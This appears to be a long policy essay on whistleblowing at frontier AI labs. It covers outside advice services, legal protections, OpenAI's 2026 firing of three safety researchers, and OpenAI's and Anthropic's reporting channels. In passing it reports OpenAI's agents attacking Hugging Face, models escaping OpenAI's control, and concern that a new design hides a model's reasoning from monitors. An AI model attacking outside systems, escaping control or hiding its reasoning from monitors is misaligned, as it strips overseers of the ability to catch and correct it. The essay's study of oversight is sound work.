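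Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, gave Labenz an example that shows why. He said that at least one frontier company had no working monitoring of its model for about three to four weeks after a major release because the system was broken. He didn't name the company, and the claim is hard to check. Suppose an employee there had asked an expert how long a lab could safely run a new model without monitoring it for misuse. The expert might well have answered "not long", which she already knew. If she had also said how long the outage lasted and what the model could do, the expert could have told her much more, but any colleague who knew about the outage would have recognised it from her question.

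Inside information helps even experts who can test a model themselves. Labenz pointed out that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, could be more confident in some conclusions about a 2025 OpenAI model because the company had told it how the model was made. An expert who answers a Third Opinion question has no access to the model or to the company's account of how it was made. The service therefore seems better suited to concerns about a company's conduct, such as an exit agreement or a broken promise to test, than to a strange result that can't be explained without the full details.

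### How many people use it

No public count of Third Opinion's cases seems to exist. AIWI was still offering the service in July 2026, but that does not show how much people have used it.

AIWI's survey of insiders suggests a need for confidential consultation. Koch said that roughly half of the respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge risks, and over 90% didn't know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers. AIWI recruited them through its own network and a public call, so they may be more worried than their colleagues, but they would probably also know more about where to find help.

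Low use would be hard to interpret. Koch estimated that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most critical problems, and guessed that serious cases might number in the dozens. Labenz remarked that if everything went well, nobody would ever call. There would also be no calls if workers had never heard of the service or didn't trust it.

Related services publish a little more data. Jennifer Gibson, co-founder of Psst.org, a non-profit for tech and government insiders, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that it received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions from 55 employees to a test version of its online safe. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* reports that requests to that organisation, which supports whistleblowers in many fields, more than tripled in 2025. Neither figure counts people at frontier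 developers separately, but both suggest that insiders will contact a small outside body once they know it exists.

### Hotlines and advice lines

The hotline that Frazier proposed in MIT Technology Review would put workers in touch with volunteers who have AI expertise. It would be much faster than Third Opinion. A worker could explain her doubt, answer questions and correct a misunderstanding within minutes, whereas written questions and answers can take weeks. But the volunteer on duty might lack the relevant expertise. An expert on how models leak private data may know little about biological weapons, and a caller can't easily judge the limits of the volunteer's knowledge. A hotline would probably need generalists to take the first call and a list of specialists to consult, which would make it similar to Third Opinion, but by phone.

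A confidential advice line can run on a large scale. Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied call notes from the British charity Protect, formerly called Public Concern at Work. According to AIWI, Protect now advises on about 3,000 cases a year for free. It isn't a law firm, but its advisers are legally qualified and can refer callers to specialised lawyers. They serve workers in every industry, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how many AI researchers would call.

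These advisers know how to raise a concern, but they may not know whether a test result is dangerous. AIWI acknowledges that most whistleblower support organisations have no AI specialists and offers to lend them some. Technical experts also need legal advice. Koch described a Google researcher who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct. The researcher had happened to use certain words in internal emails, including "fraud" as Koch recalled, which later helped bring the case under whistleblower protection. Only a lawyer would have known to suggest those words in advance. A worker with an unusual safety concern may need both kinds of adviser and may not know which to call first.

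### The ombudsperson inside the organisation

An organisational ombudsperson works inside the organisation or under contract to it. The profession's standards are based on four principles. Independence means that no line manager directs the ombudsperson's work. Neutrality means that the ombudsperson takes neither the worker's side nor the company's. Informality means that the ombudsperson doesn't conduct formal investigations or make binding decisions, and that telling an ombudsperson about a problem doesn't count as notifying the company. Confidentiality means that the ombudsperson doesn't reveal who came or what they said without permission, with a narrow exception for an imminent risk of serious harm.

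An internal ombudsperson who hears of the same weakness from four teams can tell senior management that there is a pattern without identifying anyone. Dutch confidential advisers often neglected this part of the job. An outside adviser such as AIWI can't report such patterns to a worker's company, since it often won't know which company she works for.

In 2016 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies operate, reviewed ombuds offices across the federal government and recommended that agencies consider creating more. Ombuds in the review credited their offices with finding new problems and patterns, prompting changes in procedure, and settling disputes before they became formal complaints or lawsuits. This evidence is largely self-reported and comes mainly from disputes about employment and dealings with the public, where a conversation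 can often solve the problem. A dispute over whether a model is safe to release may not allow a compromise.

At an AI company, trust is the harder problem, because the company pays the ombudsperson and can close the office even if the ombudsperson follows the standards faithfully. An ombudsperson also probably can't judge a technical concern alone, and would need permission to bring in someone who can. I expect such an office to work best for workers who believe their company means well and has overlooked something.

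### Waiting for a second person

Some workers are fairly sure of what they have seen but don't want to be the only ones to report it. *Information Escrows* (Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, 2012) proposes that people in this position give sensitive information to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions set in advance. For example, someone who has been harassed might deposit a complaint that goes to the authorities only if another person accuses the same man, so neither has to come forward first.

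Psst.org applies this idea to tech and government. Time reported that it opened its safe in January 2025 to overcome what Gibson calls the "first mover problem", in which several insiders may share a concern but never find out about each other. According to Psst, a depositor can keep her statement encrypted unless it matches someone else's, send it to Psst's lawyers at once, or store it privately with a date stamp in case she wants it later. If there is a match, the lawyers contact the depositors and connect them only if both agree. A depositor who chooses to hear from a lawyer, now or after a match, confirms that she is seeking legal advice. Psst relies on this confirmation to make the exchange privileged.

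Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reports that Psst has five staff, supported by lawyers who work for free or for a share of any winnings. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Psst can also take a matter to journalists it trusts, so information deposited with it may eventually lead to much more than a consultation normally does.

A deposited statement is more likely to be matched when more people noticed the same problem. Suppose four colleagues also noticed a flaw, and each independently has a 10% chance of depositing a statement about it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the company had divided up the work so that only one colleague noticed, the chance would be 10%. Semafor reports that companies increasingly restrict information in this way. At a secretive lab, an escrow might therefore hold most statements indefinitely,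 and a worker who feels she has already acted by depositing one may be less inclined to do more.

Another difficulty is that a prankster or a hostile manager could invent a matching concern to expose a depositor. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) has designed a way for depositors to prove where they work while revealing as little else as possible. This keeps out strangers but not managers, who work there too, so the lawyers still need to talk with each side separately.

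Ed Pierson, who blew the whistle on Boeing's 737 MAX, has said that connecting with other employees through such a safe might have revealed a fuller picture earlier and possibly saved lives, according to ASML. Pierson sits on Psst's board, but his point is plausible because many people at Boeing could see parts of the problem. This kind of escrow is much less useful to someone who is alone in seeing an odd result and needs to know what it means.

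### An advice body in a public office

Beri and Baker suggest that a public whistleblower office for AI could include a body to advise people before they report. They argue that whistleblowers are often under severe stress, which may impair their decisions, and cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which 13 reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. They also argue that breaches of AI rules may not be obvious. An employee may struggle to tell whether she has "reasonable cause" to believe that a system is high-risk before anyone has released or used it, and the advice body would help her work that out.

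Such a body would know better than any volunteer what the regulator will accept as a report. But workers would also take its answers more seriously than a volunteer's. A worker who hears from the government that she lacks reasonable cause will probably drop the matter, even if the official only meant that her evidence was thin so far. A government body would also bring back the problem that led Saunders to ask for an outside adviser, unless the law separated the advisers from the enforcement staff and freed them from any duty to pass on what they hear. Workers would also have little trust in it at first. In AIWI's survey, Koch said, no respondent was confident that the government would understand a concern and act on it.

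| Design | Who answers | What they know | Record kept | Must they act? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Opinion | Independent experts recruited for each question | Their field, and the question without its confidential details | Encrypted exchange, deleted after 21 days of inactivity | No; AIWI acts only with consent | AIWI, a non-profit project with some donor support |
| Frazier's hotline (proposed) | Volunteers with AI expertise | Their field, and what the caller tells them | To be settled | To be settled | To be settled |
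| Ombudsperson | A neutral person in or under contract to the organisation | Its people, rules and habits | Normally nothing that identifies the visitor | No, with an exception for imminent serious harm | The organisation |
| Protect | Legally qualified advisers | Whistleblowing law and workplace practice | Advisers' notes, in the calls studied from 2009 and 2010 | No | The charity; free to callers |
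| Psst.org | Lawyers | The law, and the full statement once they decrypt it | Encrypted deposit | No; the depositor decides | The non-profit and lawyers working free or for a share of winnings |
| Public advice body (proposed) | Staff of the whistleblower office | The regulator's own threshold | To be settled; perhaps an official file | Depends on the law that creates it | The public |

### When the adviser is wrong

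AIWI doesn't guarantee that its experts' answers are correct, but consulting several of them helps. If three experts each recognise 80% of serious concerns and their mistakes are independent, a majority will miss a serious concern about 10% of the time, compared with 20% for a single expert.

The three experts' mistakes won't be fully independent, though, because they all read the same question. If the worker has left out the decisive fact, to protect herself or because she didn't realise it mattered, all three may wrongly reassure her, and asking more experts the same question wouldn't help.

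A correct answer can also mislead. Suppose the experts tell Tom that a lab may reasonably keep its evaluations private if it shares them with a government testing institute. Tom wrongly assumes that Omega does this, and the experts never find out about his mistake. As a precaution, the experts could list the facts that would reverse each reassuring answer. Tom would then know what to check, and to move to a privileged conversation if he couldn't check it himself.

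Deletion makes these errors hard to study. A service that keeps nothing about its cases can't learn how many of the concerns it eased later proved serious, so nobody can say whether its experts' accuracy is closer to 80% or 60%. I don't think AIWI should keep the conversations, but it could invite workers to answer two or three anonymous questions some months later and publish only the totals.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

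Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, and independent experts are often former colleagues, friends or future employees of the people whose work they judge. AIWI excludes anyone with a meaningful involvement in an organisation related to the worker's own, but it asks her only what type of organisation she works for. If she doesn't name her employer, AIWI can't fully check for conflicts. The experts are anonymous by default, so she can't check either unless she asks for their names. Workers with a sensitive concern should probably always ask before the experts see their question.

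Staff at the companies that test models for the labs have some of the most relevant expertise outside the labs, but Koch pointed out that a lab can refuse them access in future. An evaluator who tells a worker that her lab's testing is inadequate may also be criticising one of their own company's customers.

AIWI, which arranges the advice, also has interests. Its campaigning might incline it to take concerns seriously, though it says it shares the labs' interest in avoiding false alarms. Koch said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems. The letter did not concern any consultation, but a small non-profit that can't afford a lawsuit might become more cautious in everything it does.

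### An urgent danger heard in confidence

Suppose a worker tells AIWI that in two days her lab will release a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. AIWI says it can try to speed up its usual process, which takes several weeks. It could also urge her to go to a lawyer or an authority immediately. If she refuses, AIWI can't do more without breaking its promise not to act without consent. It also may not know her name or the lab's, so it would have little to tell anyone.

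Other advisers would know more, so they would face a harder choice about whether to break confidence. An ombudsperson who judged the danger imminent could do so under the profession's exception. In most American states, a lawyer may do so to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but usually doesn't have to. The worst place for a warning of imminent danger is a deposit that the worker has chosen to keep encrypted until a matching report arrives, because nobody would read it in time.

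The workers with the gravest concerns are the most likely to trigger an emergency exception to confidentiality, and some of them will stay away if they know it exists. An absolute promise of confidentiality would bring more of them in, at the risk that an adviser who knows of a coming disaster says nothing. A narrow exception seems the better choice to me, as long as the adviser explains it before the worker describes anything. The worker can then begin with a hypothetical question and decide how much more to reveal.

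## What protects a worker who seeks outside advice

An adviser can promise to keep a conversation secret, but an employer who learns of it may still punish the worker. Whistleblower law often does little to prevent this, because protection usually depends on who receives the information. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, for example, doesn't cover a report to an independent researcher. A worker who suspects that a test result reveals a violation might therefore be protected if she reported it directly to a state agency, but not if she first asked an outside expert whether she had understood the result.

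Her confidentiality agreement adds to the risk. If it forbids her to share company information with outsiders, showing an expert the result may breach it even if the expert tells no one. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported a related complaint from the Right to Warn signatories, who said such agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

A question that contains no company information is much safer. The company may still have separate rules about which outsiders employees can talk to and how, and it may dismiss someone for breaking them.

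### Lawyers, ombudspersons and outside experts

A lawyer is usually the safest person to tell about confidential facts, because legal privilege can keep statements made to get legal advice out of later proceedings. Privilege covers the conversation but does not give the worker permission to copy company files. If the lawyer wants a technical expert to judge a test result, the worker should ask whether privilege will extend to that expert before the expert sees anything.

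British law specifically protects disclosures that a worker makes to obtain legal advice. This is valuable because it covers the consultation itself, whether or not a report follows. But the rule doesn't cover a conversation with a machine learning researcher about an odd evaluation, even if the worker needs that conversation to decide whether to report.

A worker's confidentiality agreement is less of an obstacle to consulting an ombudsperson, since the company appointed this person to hear employees' problems. But the conversation may not stay confidential if the matter reaches court. Ombudspersons keep conversations confidential as a professional standard, and they would need a legal privilege to refuse to reveal what a worker said when one side in a lawsuit demanded it. American courts have considered claims to such a privilege, including in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas*, but a worker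 can't count on a court accepting one. It's worth asking what notes the ombudsperson keeps, because they could become evidence.

Independent experts and non-profits are often the best placed to answer a technical question, but a worker often has the least legal protection when she consults them. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive offers some help through free advice and protection for people who assist a reporter. That protection matters in a small field, where an expert may fear for their own job or contracts. But it doesn't by itself protect the person asking, and someone who hasn't decided whether to report may not clearly count as a "reporter". A European worker would do well to ask a lawyer whether the directive covers an exploratory talk before relying on it.

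### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how contact with outside experts can end in dismissal, although it did not involve an advice service. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni was working on a commitment between companies to preserve monitorability, which is people's ability to follow a model's written reasoning and catch misbehaviour. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

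The outsider at the centre of the dispute was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR had hired him as a contractor to help read the logs of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Balesni said he sent Greenblatt a proposal on monitorability, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

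On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

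OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking its rules on information, and that their views on safety played no part. In a statement of 9 October, reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in public. They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.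 Details of a model's design are very valuable to competitors, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for a leak.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company and were not The Information's source. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, they wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. By their account, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak made every effort to follow those in place at the time, while Balesni checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months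 of warnings about the loss of monitorability.

Wang's case differs because it involves an executive's email rather than outside contact. She said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed the executive's inbox. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

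### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's public statement cited only a "breach of trust" and mishandled information, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company hasn't said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which policy each of them violated. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, but the researchers say they never received a written explanation either, so the secrecy can't be only for their benefit.

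The reason for Wang's dismissal is especially unclear, since OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the email access itself. The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, which the three say nobody at OpenAI raised with them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, whose source isn't publicly known.

Without these facts, an outsider can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly right. For example, an employee whose job includes talking to evaluators can still tell them too much, and a company can punish a real but minor breach harshly because the employee is a critic. thezvi, who sympathized with the three, accepted in the commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's first statement was consistent with anything from a pretext to a breach that left the company no choice.

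In a letter of 29 October led by Representative Greg Casar, twenty members of Congress asked OpenAI what the researchers shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The letter also asks whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer, but no reply appears to be public, nor does any lawsuit by the three researchers. California sued the company in November, but the attorney general's remarks in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concern a culture that prioritised growth over safety and incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its models.

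### How far the case bears on seeking advice

Korbak and Balesni were in contact with Greenblatt about joint work, under their own names and on an app their employer hadn't approved, not asking a confidential adviser whether a worry was justified. Someone who sends an anonymous question containing no company information gives her employer much less to find or object to. Three disputed dismissals at one company also can't show how often employers punish workers for seeking advice.

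The case shows that permission to speak to an outsider may not cover every subject or channel. Balesni says he had authorisation to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI itself had put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, but neither fact protected them. A worker whose manager approves an outside conversation should get that approval in writing, including which topics and means of communication it covers.

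Precautions can also look like concealment. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, yet he and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited them as a reason for the dismissals. Deleting an exchange with an adviser keeps it from a later search but destroys the worker's best evidence that she disclosed nothing confidential. She could leave an exact copy of her question with a lawyer before sending it, which would preserve the evidence without keeping it on her phone.

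In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, a commentary from that year, relates his claims that he had shared it six months earlier and that OpenAI told him a separate memo about security was why he was fired rather than warned. If his account is accurate, the informal exchange gave OpenAI an official reason to fire him over the memo. A worker who asks for advice can't know whether she will later fall out with her employer over another matter, so she should leave confidential information out of her question even while relations are good.

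In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) criticized the 2026 dismissals, writing that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. As AIWI's founder, Koch has a professional interest in the issue. The criticism is strong if OpenAI dismissed these people for contacting evaluators, but the reason for the dismissals is disputed.

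Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals may deter others. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but even a small perceived risk could deter a worker. In the decision model used earlier, a worker who put the probability of a serious concern at 0.2 would not call if she faced a one-in-four chance of losing 30. If she fears losing a career worth 300 to her, a chance of about 2% is enough to stop her. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company's assurance that it punishes only real breaches may not be enough when nobody outside the company knows what the breach was.

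### Removing confidential details from the question

The easiest protection is to ask without revealing anything confidential, as Third Opinion requires. A worker can do this without waiting for her company or a legislature to act. But some technical concerns can't be explained without confidential details. Suppose she fears that a new design will make a model's reasoning unreadable. The design is both the substance of her concern and one of the company's most valuable secrets, so a question that omits it may leave the expert with nothing to assess.

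The worker also has to decide what counts as confidential, and her employer may disagree. Balesni says he took care to remove sensitive details from the document he shared, and OpenAI dismissed him anyway, though it hasn't said whether it objected to that document. Having a lawyer check the wording first would reduce the risk of an honest mistake, but it would take longer and could be expensive.

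### Approved advisers

A company could state publicly which outside advisers employees may consult, through which channels and on which subjects. Korbak and colleagues similarly urged OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company, since it could enforce them without appearing to have invented them afterwards.

Anthropic offers some of this protection to employees who consult METR. In October 2026, it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. Employees therefore know what they can share, but one with a concern about a model architecture would still need another adviser.

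On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its models and safeguards and can talk to some of its researchers. Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors have no access to Slack and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. The three dismissed researchers all criticised the arrangement as a retreat from the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

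Rules like these may suit an evaluation, where OpenAI wants to protect its secrets and the assessor wants to publish. They aren't designed for a worker who wants to ask privately whether she should worry. She would need an assurance that the adviser won't tell the company who called or what about, and none of the published terms that thezvi quotes gives her one.

The main drawback of an approved list is that the company writes it. The company can leave out critics, remove an adviser who takes too many concerns seriously, or choose organisations that depend on it for access. An independent body could choose the advisers instead, with the company free to object only on stated grounds such as a conflict of interest or poor security. That would cost money for vetting and secure systems, and an adviser who hears secrets from several rival companies would be an attractive target for thieves.

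### Protecting the consultation by law

A legislature could instead make the consultation itself a protected disclosure. Employers then couldn't punish workers for talking confidentially with a qualified adviser to decide whether to report, and confidentiality agreements couldn't forbid it. This would address Sayidali and colleagues' complaint that the pending American bills help only people who have already spoken up. It would also protect workers at companies that refuse to approve any advisers.

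The law would have to define who counts as a qualified adviser. If only lawyers qualify, a worker still can't show a technical expert a result she doesn't understand, but accepting any self-described expert would let an employee who passes secrets to a competitor's friend claim to have been seeking advice. Under a reasonable compromise, the adviser would have to register in advance and accept a legal duty of secrecy, and the worker could share only what the question requires. Registration would exclude some good advisers. Workers could also misjudge how much they need to share, so the law should excuse honest mistakes about that.

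Even under a well-drafted law, it could be hard to prove why a worker was dismissed. An employer can say that it dismissed her for mishandling information rather than for seeking advice, and a court would have to decide which was true. It would help to require the employer to tell her in writing specifically what she allegedly shared, with whom and against which rule. Where the details are secret, the employer could give them to her and her lawyer in confidence. Honest employers would have some extra paperwork and could not add new reasons later.

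## How reporting inside an AI company works

An internal report has a major advantage over outside advice because the worker can show her employer the test result, the model and the emails undisguised without breaching her confidentiality agreement. She chooses how to submit the report but then gives up control of it. People who work for the company decide who investigates, what counts as an answer and whether to tell the board. A good policy limits their discretion, so the details of the policy matter more than a promise to listen.

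### Which companies have published their rules

In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, for frontier AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates how open each company is about its policy. A company at Level 0 discloses only that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to evaluate, including deadlines, appeals and guarantees of independence. At Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and the share of reporters who later left. The ratings measure only openness, so a company with a bad policy could still score well.

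OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before the campaign began. Anthropic's was still private in November 2025, although the company had described parts of it in a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published a partial policy the next month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits the company with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, because less than three months earlier California's governor had signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to have an internal reporting channel.

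At that point Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments, and no company had reached Level 2. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent, answered Transformer's questions about whether they would publish. Of the five companies that had lacked a public policy, only Anthropic released one in the campaign's first half-year, and it may have had other reasons for doing so.

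### How a report enters OpenAI

Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI discovers that her team has skipped a test called for by the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), issued in January, allows her to report this whether she is an employee, an intern or a contractor. Contractors should normally go to their own employer first if the matter isn't urgent and doesn't involve OpenAI's staff.

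OpenAI's policy separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy. A safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The skipped test could be either, because OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern but classes an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. The evaluator may not know whether somebody skipped the test on purpose, which affects how the company will handle her report.

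An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI prefers that employees raise safety concerns in ordinary working discussions, because judging a concern can take a lot of context. Employees can still take safety concerns to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

OpenAI wants to hear from people even if they aren't sure that what they saw amounts to misconduct. They don't have to show that a catastrophe is likely, and the company promises to protect anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention.

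Anonymity is harder to guarantee. OpenAI writes that it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify a reporter, and it can exchange messages with her there without learning her name. The Right to Warn signatories had asked for a "verifiably anonymous" process, and an employee has no obvious way to verify this one. The report's content is probably the bigger problem, as with a question to an outside adviser. Its details can identify the reporter, but without them OpenAI may find the report too vague to investigate.

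If a worker gives her name when reporting a concern, OpenAI promises to share it only with people who need to know. The policy's European appendix also requires her explicit consent before the company reveals her identity beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. The main policy, which covers workers in San Francisco, has no such consent rule.

### An investigation for misconduct, a review for safety

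OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to an investigating team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, and agrees with "the appropriate manager" on the outcome and any discipline. If the allegations are serious enough, OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee.

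A safety concern takes a different path, which OpenAI explicitly doesn't consider a formal investigation. Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts to determine whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision in which the appropriate people took part. Otherwise they may escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

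This review could work very well if the skipped test was an oversight, because the team may run the test once the head of the launch learns it was missed. But if the head of the launch knew the test had been skipped and went ahead anyway, the reviewers could close the concern without anyone deciding whether the model was safe to release.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for this design. Compliance staff can't settle a technical dispute between safety researchers, and a company can't give every employee a veto over its releases. The policy points out that experts often disagree in good faith. Checking that the decision-makers have the facts also fixes what may be the most common failure in a large organisation, that the person in charge never heard about the problem.

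Internal reporting does little when executives have heard a concern and disagree with it. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in the New York Times report *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, described two employees who emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

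The account comes from emails that the Times saw and from employees it didn't name. Nobody can say whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. The two apparently wrote to executives directly instead of using the Integrity Line, but it isn't clear that the line would have helped, because a reviewer checking whether senior people knew about the concern when they made the decision could have concluded that they did. The Safety and Security Committee would have been a more useful recipient, since its members sit on the board and don't answer to the executives who set the schedule. Under the policy, the company decides whether a concern goes to the committee.

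### Feedback and appeal

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), a named reporter might receive feedback "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis". The 2026 version is much better. OpenAI now promises an update within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances, and tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue. In cases such as retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it may also contact her 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated against her.

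These deadlines appear in the policy's section on misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI commits only to tell the reporter when its review has finished. The evaluator might therefore not get an answer until after the release, and without a deadline she lacks one of the clearest signals that she should take a concern further.

If OpenAI answers that the right people had enough information, its policy gives the person who raised the concern no way to appeal. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) identifies the lack of an appeal, or of a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee, as one of the main remaining gaps. The person can report again with new facts, and the policy makes clear that they can also go to a public authority without notifying OpenAI first.

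AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It had sent its assessment to OpenAI, which replied that a revision was already under way, so the changes can't all be credited to AIWI.

### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its commitments on managing severe risks. The whistleblowing policy Anthropic published in December 2025 governs only the anonymous channel. The company handles other misconduct under policies that weren't public at the time.

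Employees and board members can use the channel. It seems that research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models can too. Reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about the officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president.

An evaluator who discovered a skipped test at Anthropic would report it to someone who understands the policy and has the standing to act on it. That is an advantage over a compliance department that must first find an expert. But the officer's title suggests that he is also responsible for making the policy work, which gives him a conflict of interest when someone reports that it has failed. The exception for the officer's own conduct covers an accusation against him, but it might not cover a report that a test he approved was too weak.

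The narrow scope also means that if Anthropic loosened a commitment in its scaling policy, breaking the old commitment would no longer be noncompliance, and a worker who thought the change was dangerous would have to use the general forum. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern doesn't have this weakness because it depends on possible harm rather than a broken commitment.

The table compares these channels with the minimum under SB 53.

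| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, safety concern | Anthropic, scaling policy | SB 53 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone who works for OpenAI, including contractors | The same | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Subject | A broken law or company policy | Any good-faith concern about harm from the technology | A suspected breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy | A catastrophic danger or a violation of the act |
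| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Who handles them | Compliance, Employee Relations or Security teams | Compliance, with experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Left to the company |
| Higher recipient | Audit Committee, at OpenAI's discretion | Leadership or a board committee, at OpenAI's discretion | The president, if the report concerns the officer | Officers and directors, every quarter |
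| Time limits | Acknowledgement in two business days, update in 30 days | None stated | AIWI mentions none | Monthly updates |

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 limits this discretion for large frontier developers. According to AIWI, they must provide an anonymous channel and update the person who made the report every month while they investigate. They must also report to their officers and directors each quarter on whistleblowing activity, notify employees of their rights each year, and have a separate process for reports that implicate senior leaders.

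AIWI considers OpenAI's policy to meet the act's core requirements, but the policy doesn't explicitly commit the company to any of those four duties. OpenAI may carry them out anyway, but an employee can't tell from the policy, for example, who would handle a complaint about the chief executive. OpenAI does, however, open the anonymous channel to its whole workforce, whereas the act protects only a limited group.

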